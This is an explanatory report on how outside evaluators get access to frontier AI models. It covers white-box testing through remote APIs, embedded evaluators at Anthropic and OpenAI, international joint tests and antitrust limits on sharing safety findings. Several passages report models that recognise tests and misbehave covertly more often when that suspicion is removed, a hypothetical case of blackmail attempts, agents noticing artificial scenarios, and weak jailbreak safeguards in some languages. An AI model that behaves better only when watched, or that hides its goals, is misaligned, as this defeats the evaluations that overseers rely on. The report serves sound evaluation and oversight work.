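Time also limits what evaluators can do. Outside testers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a week or less, and the longest access to GPT-5 lasted less than 20 business days. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with three weeks or less can rarely design new methods or repeat failed tests. That would rule out much interpretability research, which may involve training new tools on the model first. Longer access has a drawback, because the developer may change the model before releasing it.

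### When a model suspects a test

Outside evaluators want access to models' activations mainly because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment that Apollo ran with OpenAI on o3. Removing passages in which o3 reasoned about being tested raised the rate of covert misbehaviour from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such passages lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%.

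Apollo needed permission to edit o3's reasoning because an ordinary API does not allow this. Apollo edited text rather than activations, so the work was not interpretability research. The method also fails when a model suspects it is being tested but does not write that down.

Anthropic's tests of its own models suggest that they suspect they are being tested more often than they say so. Claude Mythos Preview mentioned a possible test in 0.8% of cases, but probes and a tool that puts activations into words found signs of suspicion in 6.5%. A probe can detect information that the model doesn't use, so the higher figure may include cases in which the suspicion didn't affect the model's behaviour. When Anthropic suppressed the related activation patterns in two models, some kinds of misbehaviour increased.

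Apollo Research proposes that outsiders get access equivalent to what a company uses in its own tests, unless the company can show that they don't need it. For example, if Anthropic suppresses a model's suspicion during its tests, outside evaluators should be able to do the same. Apollo evaluates models for a living and would benefit from this rule, but the rule is reasonable because the company has already built the tool and would mostly need a safe way to let outsiders use it.

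### How to look inside without taking the weights

A developer can allow white-box tests through a special API while the weights stay on its own servers. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model behaves worse when it doesn't suspect a test. The test could work like this:

1. The evaluator writes pairs of similar prompts, one that looks like a test and one that looks like real use, and sends them to the developer's server.
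2. The server runs the model and returns the activations from one layer.
3. The evaluator averages each group, subtracts one average from the other and scales the result to length 1. This gives a direction, *v*, that may represent suspicion of being tested. The evaluator checks that it also separates prompts that were not used to calculate it.
4. The evaluator sends *v* back with the real test scenarios. The server removes that direction from the activations, *h*, each time the model produces a word:

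*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *v*) *v*

5. The server returns the model's answers, and the evaluator compares them with answers from the unaltered model.

The term *h* · *v* measures how strongly the pattern is present, so subtracting that amount of *v* leaves none of the pattern in *h*′. The evaluator should also repeat the test with a random direction, because any change to the activations might disrupt the model. To use invented numbers, suppose the model attempts blackmail in 2% of normal runs, 2% of runs with the random direction removed and 10% of runs with *v* removed. That would be good evidence that suspecting a test made the model less likely to attempt blackmail.

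The engineering is feasible. NDIF already runs experiments like this remotely on large open-weight models. A developer of a closed model would have to be more careful, because detailed outputs such as log-probabilities can reveal parts of a model's design. The developer could limit the number of requests and log them. It could also run the evaluator's probe on its own server and return a single score for each prompt instead of the activations.

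The developer could instead invite evaluators to work at its offices on its machines. This protects the weights in much the same way and makes it easier for evaluators to ask staff questions, but it takes more of the staff's time.

With either arrangement, the evaluator has to trust the server. It might be running a different version of the model from the one on sale, or it might not have removed *v*. Zero-knowledge proofs might solve this problem, because they can show that a computer carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers in it. Charnock and colleagues caution that such tools probably need to become more efficient before evaluators can rely on them for calculations this large. For now, an evaluator working inside the company could check the code and records instead.

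### What the companies promised

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedded evaluators, who are independent assessors with access like an employee's. He said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same.

Evaluators had been asking for something like this because testing the finished model comes too late for some risks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such a test could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo also argues that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and controls as on the model, citing METR's frontier risk report of May 2026, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March.

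### What Anthropic has done

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team this kind of access. Six METR employees have desks, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

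The restriction on architecture matters for interpretability because researchers can't trace a circuit without knowing how a model's parts connect. An assessor would also need the architecture, or a trustworthy account of it, to verify a model's opaque serial depth. Anthropic worries that METR's staff, who may also work for other companies, could leak the design. It says it will generally try to share architectural details after an internal review when the risk justifies it, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

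Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or practices. It can require METR to remove information in narrowly defined categories, and METR can object publicly without revealing what it removed. Other evaluators get less freedom:

| Anthropic's tier | Access | Publication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (SecureBio) | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions |
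| 3 (METR) | Like an employee's | Similar to tier 2 |

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access afterwards.

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. This is a less convincing choice. Anthropic pays for the evaluation directly, and the two companies already had a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

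Anthropic compares its programme to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside large banks. It admits the comparison is imperfect. A bank can't choose its regulator, whereas Anthropic picked METR and could presumably end the arrangement.

### What OpenAI has done

OpenAI's agreements with its four outside evaluators, announced on 16 November, give each a specific assignment:

| Evaluator | What it will study |
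| --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second study, of monitoring, is planned |
| Transluce | What OpenAI's own alignment tests miss |
| Goodfire | The model's internals during training |

Apollo's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI. The team will check four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests don't elicit subversion, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The design comes from Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), in which evaluators try to verify or disprove specific safety claims. A specific claim is easier to test than a general assurance that a model is safe, but evaluators could miss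 problems that no claim covers.

METR has more freedom within its assignment. It can set its own priorities, search training records and run new experiments on saved versions of the model, but only for the one training run.

Critics say this isn't the access that Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) includes OpenAI's reply that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

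Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, thinks OpenAI chose credible evaluators for valuable work but fell short of Altman's pledge. That seems right, since an employee could follow a worrying message to another team or model, while METR would have to ask for a wider assignment.

Dismissals at OpenAI may also make conversations with staff difficult. Around the start of October, the company dismissed three employees from its safety department, including Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who are listed first and second on the 2025 paper on monitorability. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for the way he communicated with METR, although communicating with METR was part of his job. Balesni said OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations.

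OpenAI disputes this, saying that the three mishandled sensitive information and that the decisions were not about raising safety concerns, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem*. The third employee, Jasmine Wang, said she was dismissed for accessing an executive's email. The public record does not make clear who is right, but other employees now have a reason to be cautious with evaluators.

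### Has an outsider used interpretability on a closed model?

Goodfire's work at OpenAI is the clearest known case of outside access. Goodfire's researchers will receive internal signals from models during training and use their company's software to look for known risks and unexpected behaviour that ordinary monitoring might miss. Goodfire calls this model forensics, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*. Goodfire plans to publish some findings as the work continues, but no public results were known by late November 2026.

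In January, outsiders hardly ever saw the internals of closed models, as Brundage and colleagues said. Goodfire's agreement changes this, though so far it gives one company access to one developer. METR's position at Anthropic might also allow it to use interpretability tools, but neither company has announced a finding from such work.

Goodfire will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The arrangement could still make the models safer, perhaps more than a public audit would, since Goodfire can point out a problem while OpenAI is still training the model. But it does less to help outsiders judge OpenAI's claims, because they will see only what Goodfire publishes.

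Anthropic invested $1 million in Goodfire in 2025. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'* reports that Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand the company's security breaches. Goodfire's managers decided that staying independent and selling to several developers could be worth more in the long run. Selling to several developers gives Goodfire a reason to protect its reputation and a reason not to upset potential customers.

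### Who decides what the public learns

As recently as 5 October, a few weeks after their pledges, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what embedded evaluators could publish, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. By 8 October, Anthropic had reportedly become more flexible with some evaluators. Its final terms with METR are much closer to what Amodei promised.

Both companies objected to parts of this account. The Indian Express quotes Anthropic as saying that the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators already known to the company controlled their own conclusions. OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve whole reports and that evaluators could disclose major redactions.

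Redactions are hard to judge because the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of a risk. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model hides its intentions because of a particular training method. The company could reasonably want to keep the method secret, but then other developers wouldn't know whether they had the same problem. Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. It can also report that OpenAI refused to confirm something Apollo learned from employees, so readers would know that something was missing, but not what it was.

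The companies also discussed having employees watch evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, but its embedded team at Anthropic can't share its work even with METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. These rules protect trade secrets, but they also make it harder for an evaluator who finds a warning sign in Claude's activations to check whether OpenAI's models have it too.

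## What do governments and scientists do together across borders?

Nine countries and the European Union test AI models together through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Scientists write two international reviews of AI safety, the International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus, and Britain leads an international research fund. The governments' joint tests have not examined the internals of any model. The Singapore Consensus discusses interpretability, but its 2026 edition expresses more doubt about the field than the 2025 edition did.

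### The Network and its change of name

The Network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lists its members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member.

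In December 2025, members met in San Diego during NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and the Network took its present name, which drops the word "safety". UK AISI, which coordinates the Network in 2026, describes the change as a new focus on the science of evaluation. That focus does not obviously include research on making models safer.

The change was smaller in practice, because the Network had worked on measurement from the start. When it ran its first joint test in 2024, the organisers wanted to learn how to test a model together, and they chose benchmarks they knew were probably too easy to reveal anything new.

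### Three joint tests

| | Pilot, 2024 | Languages, 2025 | Agents, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Models | Llama-3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Two for fraud and data leaks, two for hacking, all unnamed |
| Languages | 14 on one benchmark | 10 | 9 for fraud and data leaks |
| Material | Three public benchmarks | Over 6,000 newly translated prompts | 156 tasks per language, plus 119 hacking tasks |
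| Who took part | The US, the UK and Singapore ran it, with input from others | Every member except the US | Every member except the US |

In the pilot, the three institutes gave the same primary-school maths problems to Llama, an open-weight model from Meta, but their scores differed by more than five percentage points. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) explains how staff compared code and transcripts to find the cause. The institutes' software extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways and allowed different lengths of reasoning. After staff fixed these differences, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the American 96.4% and the British 94.8%.

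Prompts caused a larger gap on a reading test. The institutes used a score called F1, which combines precision (*P*), the share of the model's answer that is correct, with recall (*R*), the share of the correct answer that the model gives:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

For example, if the correct answer is "Paris" and the model writes "Paris, France", recall is 1 but precision is ½, so F1 is about 0.67. A prompt that asks for short answers could therefore raise the score without making the model better at reading. The American team spent extra time on its prompt and let the model reason step by step. Its score was 82.7, compared with 77.5 for Singapore and 73.3 for Britain. If the three teams had published separately, a reader might have thought they had tested different models.

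Singapore, Japan and the UK led the second test, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). It checked whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. Members presented the test in Paris in February 2025, and *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. Singapore ran the models on prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks. Institutes then graded the responses in languages their staff knew.

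One model gave acceptable responses 85.1% of the time on average, and the other 73.7%. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English. They were weakest against jailbreaks, where at least one model gave acceptable responses only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. But on privacy, both models did worse in English than in several other languages.

The institutes also had a third model grade the responses, and its grades differed from the human graders' in 18.9% of Japanese cases and 15% of Telugu ones. It often accepted responses that began with a warning and then helped anyway. In one case, a user who had a lock of a named person's hair asked about running a DNA test on it. The response mentioned legal considerations but explained what the test would need. The automated grader accepted this response, but the human grader did not.

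Local knowledge also mattered. One prompt concerned the copyright of T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. Canada's graders pointed out that the copyright had expired there in 2016, so the prompt no longer tested whether a model would help someone break the law.

The third test, on agents, came out in July 2025. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of 46% for one model and 23% for the other in the part on fraud and data leaks. These are much lower than the scores in the language test, but the models and tasks were different. A low score also does not always mean that an agent did something harmful, because an agent could fail some harmless tasks by refusing them or using its tools incorrectly. About 30% of harmless tasks in English failed because the agent could not carry them out.

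Some agents noticed that the situation was artificial. When asked to invent an identity and apply for a US social security number, one complied and described the task as an exercise. The testers found at least seven such cases in English across the two models. They blamed much of this on unrealistic tools, but in a few cases the agents seemed to notice without any clue from the tools.

The UK led the part on hacking, and the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) notes that the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran it. The testers changed one setting at a time to see which ones affected the results. The choice of benchmark mattered far more than the prompt or the available tools. Doubling one model's token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million hardly improved its results, even though it had used up the original limit in about 81%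 of its failed attempts on the harder benchmark. Such findings help an institute with little money avoid wasteful spending.

The United States helped run the pilot but is not listed as a participant in either 2025 test, though all nine other members took part in both. The published accounts do not explain why, and the US was still a member in July 2026. The hacking test still used an American institute's version of one benchmark, and the Network's later guidance builds on a document from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

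### What the tests could have learned from model internals

None of the three tests involved interpretability. Testers graded what the models wrote and did, and in the third test they also read the agents' written reasoning. They could have studied the models' internals as well, because all but one of the models in the main tests were open-weight. For Gemma 2, they could have used Google's ready-made Gemma Scope tools.

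The language test raised a question that interpretability might help answer. Suppose a model refuses to help with a crime when asked in English but agrees when asked in Korean. It may fail to recognise the Korean request as harmful, or it may recognise the harm and still not refuse. The model's answer looks the same in both cases, but a developer might need a different fix for each.

Researchers could train a probe to separate harmful from harmless requests in English, then run it on the model's activations for the same requests in Korean. If the probe still worked, the model probably represented the harm in both languages. Researchers could then strengthen the pattern the probe detects during the Korean request and see whether the model refused. If the probe failed, the model might represent the harm differently in Korean, so they would need to train another probe on Korean examples before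 concluding that the model had missed the harm.

Several institutes could run this experiment on identical weights and compare results, as they did with the maths problems. The comparison would be harder because the maths problems had agreed answers, whereas two teams can find different features in the same model and both have a reasonable case. It would still show how much a finding depends on the team that made it, and the institutes would not need a company's permission.

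### What the members have agreed on

After the San Diego meeting, members published eight areas of consensus about evaluation. Most are principles of good scientific practice. Evaluators should decide what to measure before they start, report uncertainty, check transcripts for mistakes and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work. Members also agreed that evaluators should account for different languages and cultures, a clear lesson from the second joint test.

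They left some harder questions open, including what evaluators should keep secret. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes three later papers by members. Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible, but would withhold material such as details of successful jailbreaks. France's institute advises evaluators with little money to ask first which decision a test could change. Singapore's institute discusses how to test a complete AI product, including its tools and filters, instead of the model alone.

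The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first guidance document, *Best Practice*, around the time of a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. The guide is for independent evaluators who use existing tests and have software grade the responses. It recommends that an evaluator comparing two models' knowledge of chemistry, for example, grade both models' answers in exactly the same way. The prompts may need to differ, because a prompt that suits one model could make the other seem less capable than it is. The guide also recommends checking a sample of the automated grades against human judgement, and the Japanese results from the second joint test show why this is needed.

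The document leaves out many of the tests most relevant to serious risks, including attempts to break safeguards, tests of agents, and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, such as deceptively. It is a guide to grading responses, so it does not cover interpretability either. Members plan to agree on more best practices, particularly for agents.

### Have they built common methods?

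The members have made real progress on behavioural tests. The pilot exposed errors that each institute might have missed alone. The third test applied lessons from the second, such as adding another automated grader and hiding the automated grades from the main human graders. Experts from the three institutes met weekly during the pilot to get comparable results on simple benchmarks, which suggests that common methods take a lot of work even when everyone is testing the same open-weight model.

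The countries have not benefited equally. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) calls the second test "extractive collaboration" because Kenya graded the Kiswahili responses and wrote the analysis but did not choose the models, define the measures or repeat the test. Singapore ran the models and built the main tools. The criticism is fair, but much of it would also apply to Canada, France and South Korea, which worked on results Singapore had produced. Only Australia and Japan ran independent versions of the test.

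Kenya's institute did more in the third test, writing ten fraud tasks and their simulated tools and helping analyse the hacking results. But Singapore still ran the agents that Kenya's staff graded. An institute that can only grade another's results cannot easily check whether a different setup would have changed them, and the pilot showed that small differences in setup can matter.

A bigger limitation is that the Network has no apparent power over companies. Its guidance is voluntary, and it cannot order a developer to provide a model's activations. The European Commission's power to demand access to models comes from EU law and does not extend to the other members. UK AISI mentioned no common budget in its two 2026 announcements. The members can still pool staff and ideas, which is enough to test open-weight models and write guidance.

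The narrower focus on measurement is easier to defend, because governments that disagree about how strictly to regulate AI can still agree on how to score a test. Researchers also disagree about which interpretability methods work, so official guidance on them might be premature, but this disagreement is a reason to run joint experiments. The Network tested agents before it had agreed on how to test them, and its organisers presented the work as a way to learn how.

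### Two scientific reviews

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it. The report reviews evidence on the abilities and risks of general-purpose AI and ways to manage those risks. Governments nominate an advisory panel, but independent scientists write the text. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), lists more than 90 contributors.

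*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) gives the number of governments supporting the report as 33, while the 2026 *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio and colleagues) gives it as 29 national governments. Support may have fallen slightly, but the second figure may leave out bodies such as the European Union, so the two may not be comparable. Supporting the report does not commit a government to fund any of the research it discusses.

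The Singapore Consensus draws on the International AI Safety Report and recommends what scientists should study next. Singapore's government organised conferences in April 2025 and May 2026, each with more than 100 participants, who commented on a draft over several rounds. The first conference had people from 11 countries and the second from 13, including staff of competing American and Chinese companies. Contributors to the 2025 edition took part as individuals, so it did not bind their employers.

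The two reviews are not independent. Bengio, Stephen Casper and Sören Mindermann worked on both in 2026, and Casper and Mindermann were lead writers of that year's Singapore Consensus. Their agreement about a risk is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two separate groups. The process may also favour cautious wording, because the Singapore text is meant to contain points of broad agreement.

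The 2026 edition gives more attention to what happens after prevention fails. The previous edition divided research into assessing risks, developing safer systems and controlling them in use. Bengio and colleagues add a fourth area, societal resilience, which includes responding to incidents and preparing institutions for misuse. They cite a growing number of incidents as the reason. They also think existing methods could have prevented many of these incidents. If so, developers need stronger incentives to use them.

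### Growing doubts about interpretability

The two editions of the Singapore Consensus describe interpretability quite differently:

| | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Section title | "Interpretability" | "Understanding system behavior and cognition" |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Offers a unique way to assess a model's internals | Unclear how much unique practical value it offers |
| What a model treats as true | In some cases, the methods can "determine" this | In some cases, the methods can "suggest" this |
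| Reading the chain of thought | Discussed under interpretability | Discussed under monitoring and control |
| Other approaches in the section | Tracing behaviour to training data, studying goals, explaining which inputs mattered | Experiments on behaviour, borrowed from psychology |

Song and colleagues hoped that interpretability could help show whether other safety methods had worked. For example, developers sometimes train a model to forget dangerous knowledge. The model may stop answering questions about it but still have the knowledge in its weights, which researchers might be able to detect by examining the model's internals. But Song and colleagues saw that interpretability still needed methods that worked at scale and found faults better than black-box tests did.

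A year later, Bengio and colleagues still could not say whether the newer methods were better than simple alternatives. They noted that some developers had begun to use interpretability in safety evaluations and to monitor running models, but said that the main goal for safety-focused research is to learn whether the new methods have practical advantages. This is a useful standard because a method can produce a convincing explanation and still find no more faults than asking the model well-chosen questions would.

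The change in wording does not prove that researchers in general have lost confidence, because different people attended the two conferences and the second took place before Anthropic published its work on the Jacobian lens in July 2026. But the 2026 edition's research priorities also lean towards behaviour. They cover seven policy areas, from cyberattacks to loss of control, and none mentions interpretability, although one calls for honest, readable chains of thought.

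Bengio and colleagues have doubts about interpretability, but they are much more confident that outside evaluators need deeper access to models. Such access has other uses, such as letting an evaluator retrain a model to see what harm it could cause. They want secure systems that hide a model's weights from evaluators and the exact tests from the developer, so that the developer cannot train the model to pass them. Interpretability researchers could use the same systems, so governments could support this work without first settling how useful interpretability is.

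### The Alignment Project

Britain has also tried to pool money for research. In July 2025, UK AISI launched the Alignment Project with an initial £15 million for work on making AI systems behave as people intend. Its partners included Canada's AI Safety Institute, Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. Researchers could apply for funding to study interpretability, among other subjects.

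A fund like this can support work that the Network's tests leave out, without needing ten members to agree on a method. For example, it could pay a university team to try the Korean experiment on Gemma. But a grant would not give the team access to closed models such as Claude or GPT-6 Astra.

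## How do competition and competition law limit sharing?

AI companies have commercial reasons to keep interpretability research and their models' internals private. Competition law (antitrust law in the US) also restricts some agreements between rivals. It is a serious obstacle to agreeing to delay a model, but a minor one to publishing research. It does little to explain why companies withhold activations from outside evaluators, who don't compete with them.

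### What a company can lose by sharing

Interpretability can improve a product as well as make it safer. Any rival can now copy the Qwen team's method of using features to stop a model from mixing languages. OpenAI explored buying Goodfire, which suggests it saw value in controlling such tools, although its main reason may have been safety.

Findings can also reveal how a company builds its models. A circuit graph shows how a model's parts connect, and Anthropic withholds its models' architecture even from METR's embedded team. OpenAI hides its models' raw reasoning partly to stop rivals from training on it.

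Publishing a fault in a model can expose a company to more legal and financial risk than publishing a research method. California's lawsuit against OpenAI cites incidents that the company had acknowledged to investigators. Investors may also react badly. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both filed confidential plans to sell shares to the public at valuations of $1 trillion or more, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*. If Anthropic found a feature for deception in Claude just before such a sale, publishing the finding could frighten buyers even if the feature had little effect on Claude's behavior.

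Sharing also takes staff time and computing power. An engineer who prepares a tool for outsiders is not working on the company's next model. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, lawyers may need a long time to review a plan to work with a rival, which deters busy researchers from asking.

Competition has also weakened companies' voluntary safety promises. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Under the revised policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

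A few months later, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. It warned that pausing alone would mostly change which company was in front. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute had asked every lab to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no lab paused. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) says this was because no lab could be confident that the others would follow.

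### How American law treats agreements between rivals

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". A court would first ask whether there was an agreement. If Anthropic delays a model on its own, there is no agreement, even if OpenAI independently decides to do the same.

If the companies did agree, the court would apply one of two tests. It judges most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, which weighs their benefits for competition against their harms. A few kinds, including agreements to fix prices or limit output, are illegal per se, which means the court condemns them whatever their justification. A promise to stop developing or releasing models could count as limiting output.

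Joint research is easier to defend because it can produce something the companies would not have made separately. Suppose Anthropic and Google build a circuit-tracing tool together and agree not to release it until both have tested it. A court would probably apply the rule of reason because the restriction serves a real project. This is the ancillary restraints doctrine, which Mondaq's *Collaborations In The Chemicals Industry* uses to defend joint ventures between chemical companies.

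The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes the Act's protection as only partial. According to Just Security, the Act's notification process is a poor fit for researchers who need to exchange a warning quickly and have no formal contract.

A safety argument can fail even under the rule of reason. An association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic to AI companies, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought the product.

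Other specialists disagree about how much legal risk the companies face. David Lawrence, a former policy director at the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and that the ancillary restraints doctrine protects them. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies harmed their case by calling for a slowdown. They could have proposed to develop safety protocols together and treated delayed releases as a side effect. That would help only if the joint work were real, because a court would look at what the companies did as well as what they called it.

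Losing an antitrust case would be expensive because private plaintiffs can claim three times their damages. State attorneys general can sue even if federal officials choose not to. A cautious company lawyer may therefore advise against an agreement that a court would probably uphold.

### How European law differs

Article 101 of the EU's main treaty on competition prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" that restrict competition. It allows exceptions for those that bring technical progress or similar benefits, if consumers get a fair share and the restriction goes no further than necessary, among other conditions. The European Commission can act without proving a formal agreement. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) reports that, for pricing software, an exchange of information can be enough for it to act.

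A group of carmakers worked together on technology to reduce emissions, then agreed not to go beyond what the law required. The European Commission fined them about $1 billion, according to Clubic. AI companies could make the same mistake if they agreed on a safety test and promised each other not to use a better one. A shared standard is safer, legally and otherwise, if every company remains free to exceed it.

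An American antitrust exemption would not protect companies from the European Commission, whose antitrust chief appears unlikely to welcome a slowdown. She argued in September that competition between AI companies reduces risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

### What is risky to tell a rival

The most useful official comparison comes from cybersecurity. In 2014, the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that antitrust law should not stop companies from sharing information about cyber threats. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that their statement covered technical details, such as the signs of an attack and ways to block it, rather than prices, output, customers, costs or strategic plans. Applied to AI, the distinction might look like this:

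| Easier to defend | Riskier |
| --- | --- |
| A prompt that gets around a safeguard | The date of the next release |
| Code for finding a feature | Plans for a future model's abilities |
| How often a test misses a known fault | How much the company will spend on training |
| A way to block an attack | Which customers the fault affects |

An interpretability finding can easily combine safety information with commercially sensitive information. Suppose Google tells OpenAI that a deception feature appears in layer 90 of a model due out in March. OpenAI learns about the fault, but also roughly how many layers the model has and when to expect its release. Google could describe only the method and the type of fault, but OpenAI might then find the result harder to reproduce.

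Companies have little current guidance on which collaborations with competitors are legal. The Justice Department and the FTC issued general guidelines on such collaborations in 2000. These included "safety zones" meant to make the law more predictable, according to the law firm Pillsbury. *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance* (2026) reports that the agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 and opened an inquiry into new ones on 23 February 2026.

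The FTC asked, among other things, whether companies need more guidance on sharing information and data. RAND and several other research groups urged the agencies to address AI security. Comments were due on 24 April, according to DLA Piper (2026), and the agencies were still working on the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). There is no public sign that they had issued a replacement by the end of November.

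### Publishing a tool

Antitrust law is a weak justification for keeping an interpretability method secret, because a company takes little antitrust risk when it publishes research on its own and makes it available to everyone. Anthropic, for example, did not need a rival's agreement to release its library for tracing circuits, and any company could download it. The risk would rise if several companies agreed on which tools to withhold, or designed a shared tool so that smaller competitors couldn't use it.

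### Exchanging faults privately

Suppose OpenAI discovers that a certain kind of training makes models hide their goals, and privately sends Anthropic a method for detecting the problem. Antitrust law applies because the two are competitors, but the exchange resembles sharing information about cyber threats. The companies could reduce the antitrust risk by leaving out commercial plans and deciding separately how to respond.

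Competition law does not prevent all sharing, since members of the Frontier Model Forum already share information about some vulnerabilities. They have been more cautious about distillation. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, testified that members "have not had a conversation about how to counter it" because of antitrust concerns, and that they had been careful even about discussing how to identify it.

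This is good evidence that legal uncertainty limits some cooperation, although it comes from an industry body. Countering distillation is harder to defend than exchanging a technical warning because it might require companies to jointly restrict access to new models, which a court could see as a limit on output.

### Agreeing to delay a release

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers are then told about the result and pause work on similar models until someone has investigated the danger and reduced it. An interpretability test could trigger the pause in the same way, for example if a probe found signs of a hidden goal. Felstead explains that the legal risk depends on how the companies commit themselves:

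| Arrangement | Antitrust risk |
| --- | --- |
| Each company decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each company has a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers pauses | Easier to defend than a direct agreement, but one company's failed test still stops another's work |
| The companies promise each other to pause | High, because a court could treat it as illegal per se |

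Unfortunately, the commitments, checks and penalties that would make a pause credible also make it easier to prove that the companies had an agreement.

The same problem could affect access for interpretability researchers. A recent executive order asks companies to let the US government review new frontier models for 30 days before release, although earlier reports mentioned 90. Outside evaluators often need more than a few weeks to develop new tests. A company that allowed 90 days on its own could lose customers to its rivals, but if all the companies agreed to 90 days, they would be jointly delaying their products.

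Congress could avoid this by requiring the longer period. Felstead argues that companies obeying a law are plainly not conspiring with each other, though he thinks such a law is unlikely in the near term.

### The dispute over an exemption

By July 2026, some AI leaders were openly discussing a slowdown. After the attack on Hugging Face, Sam Altman said, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

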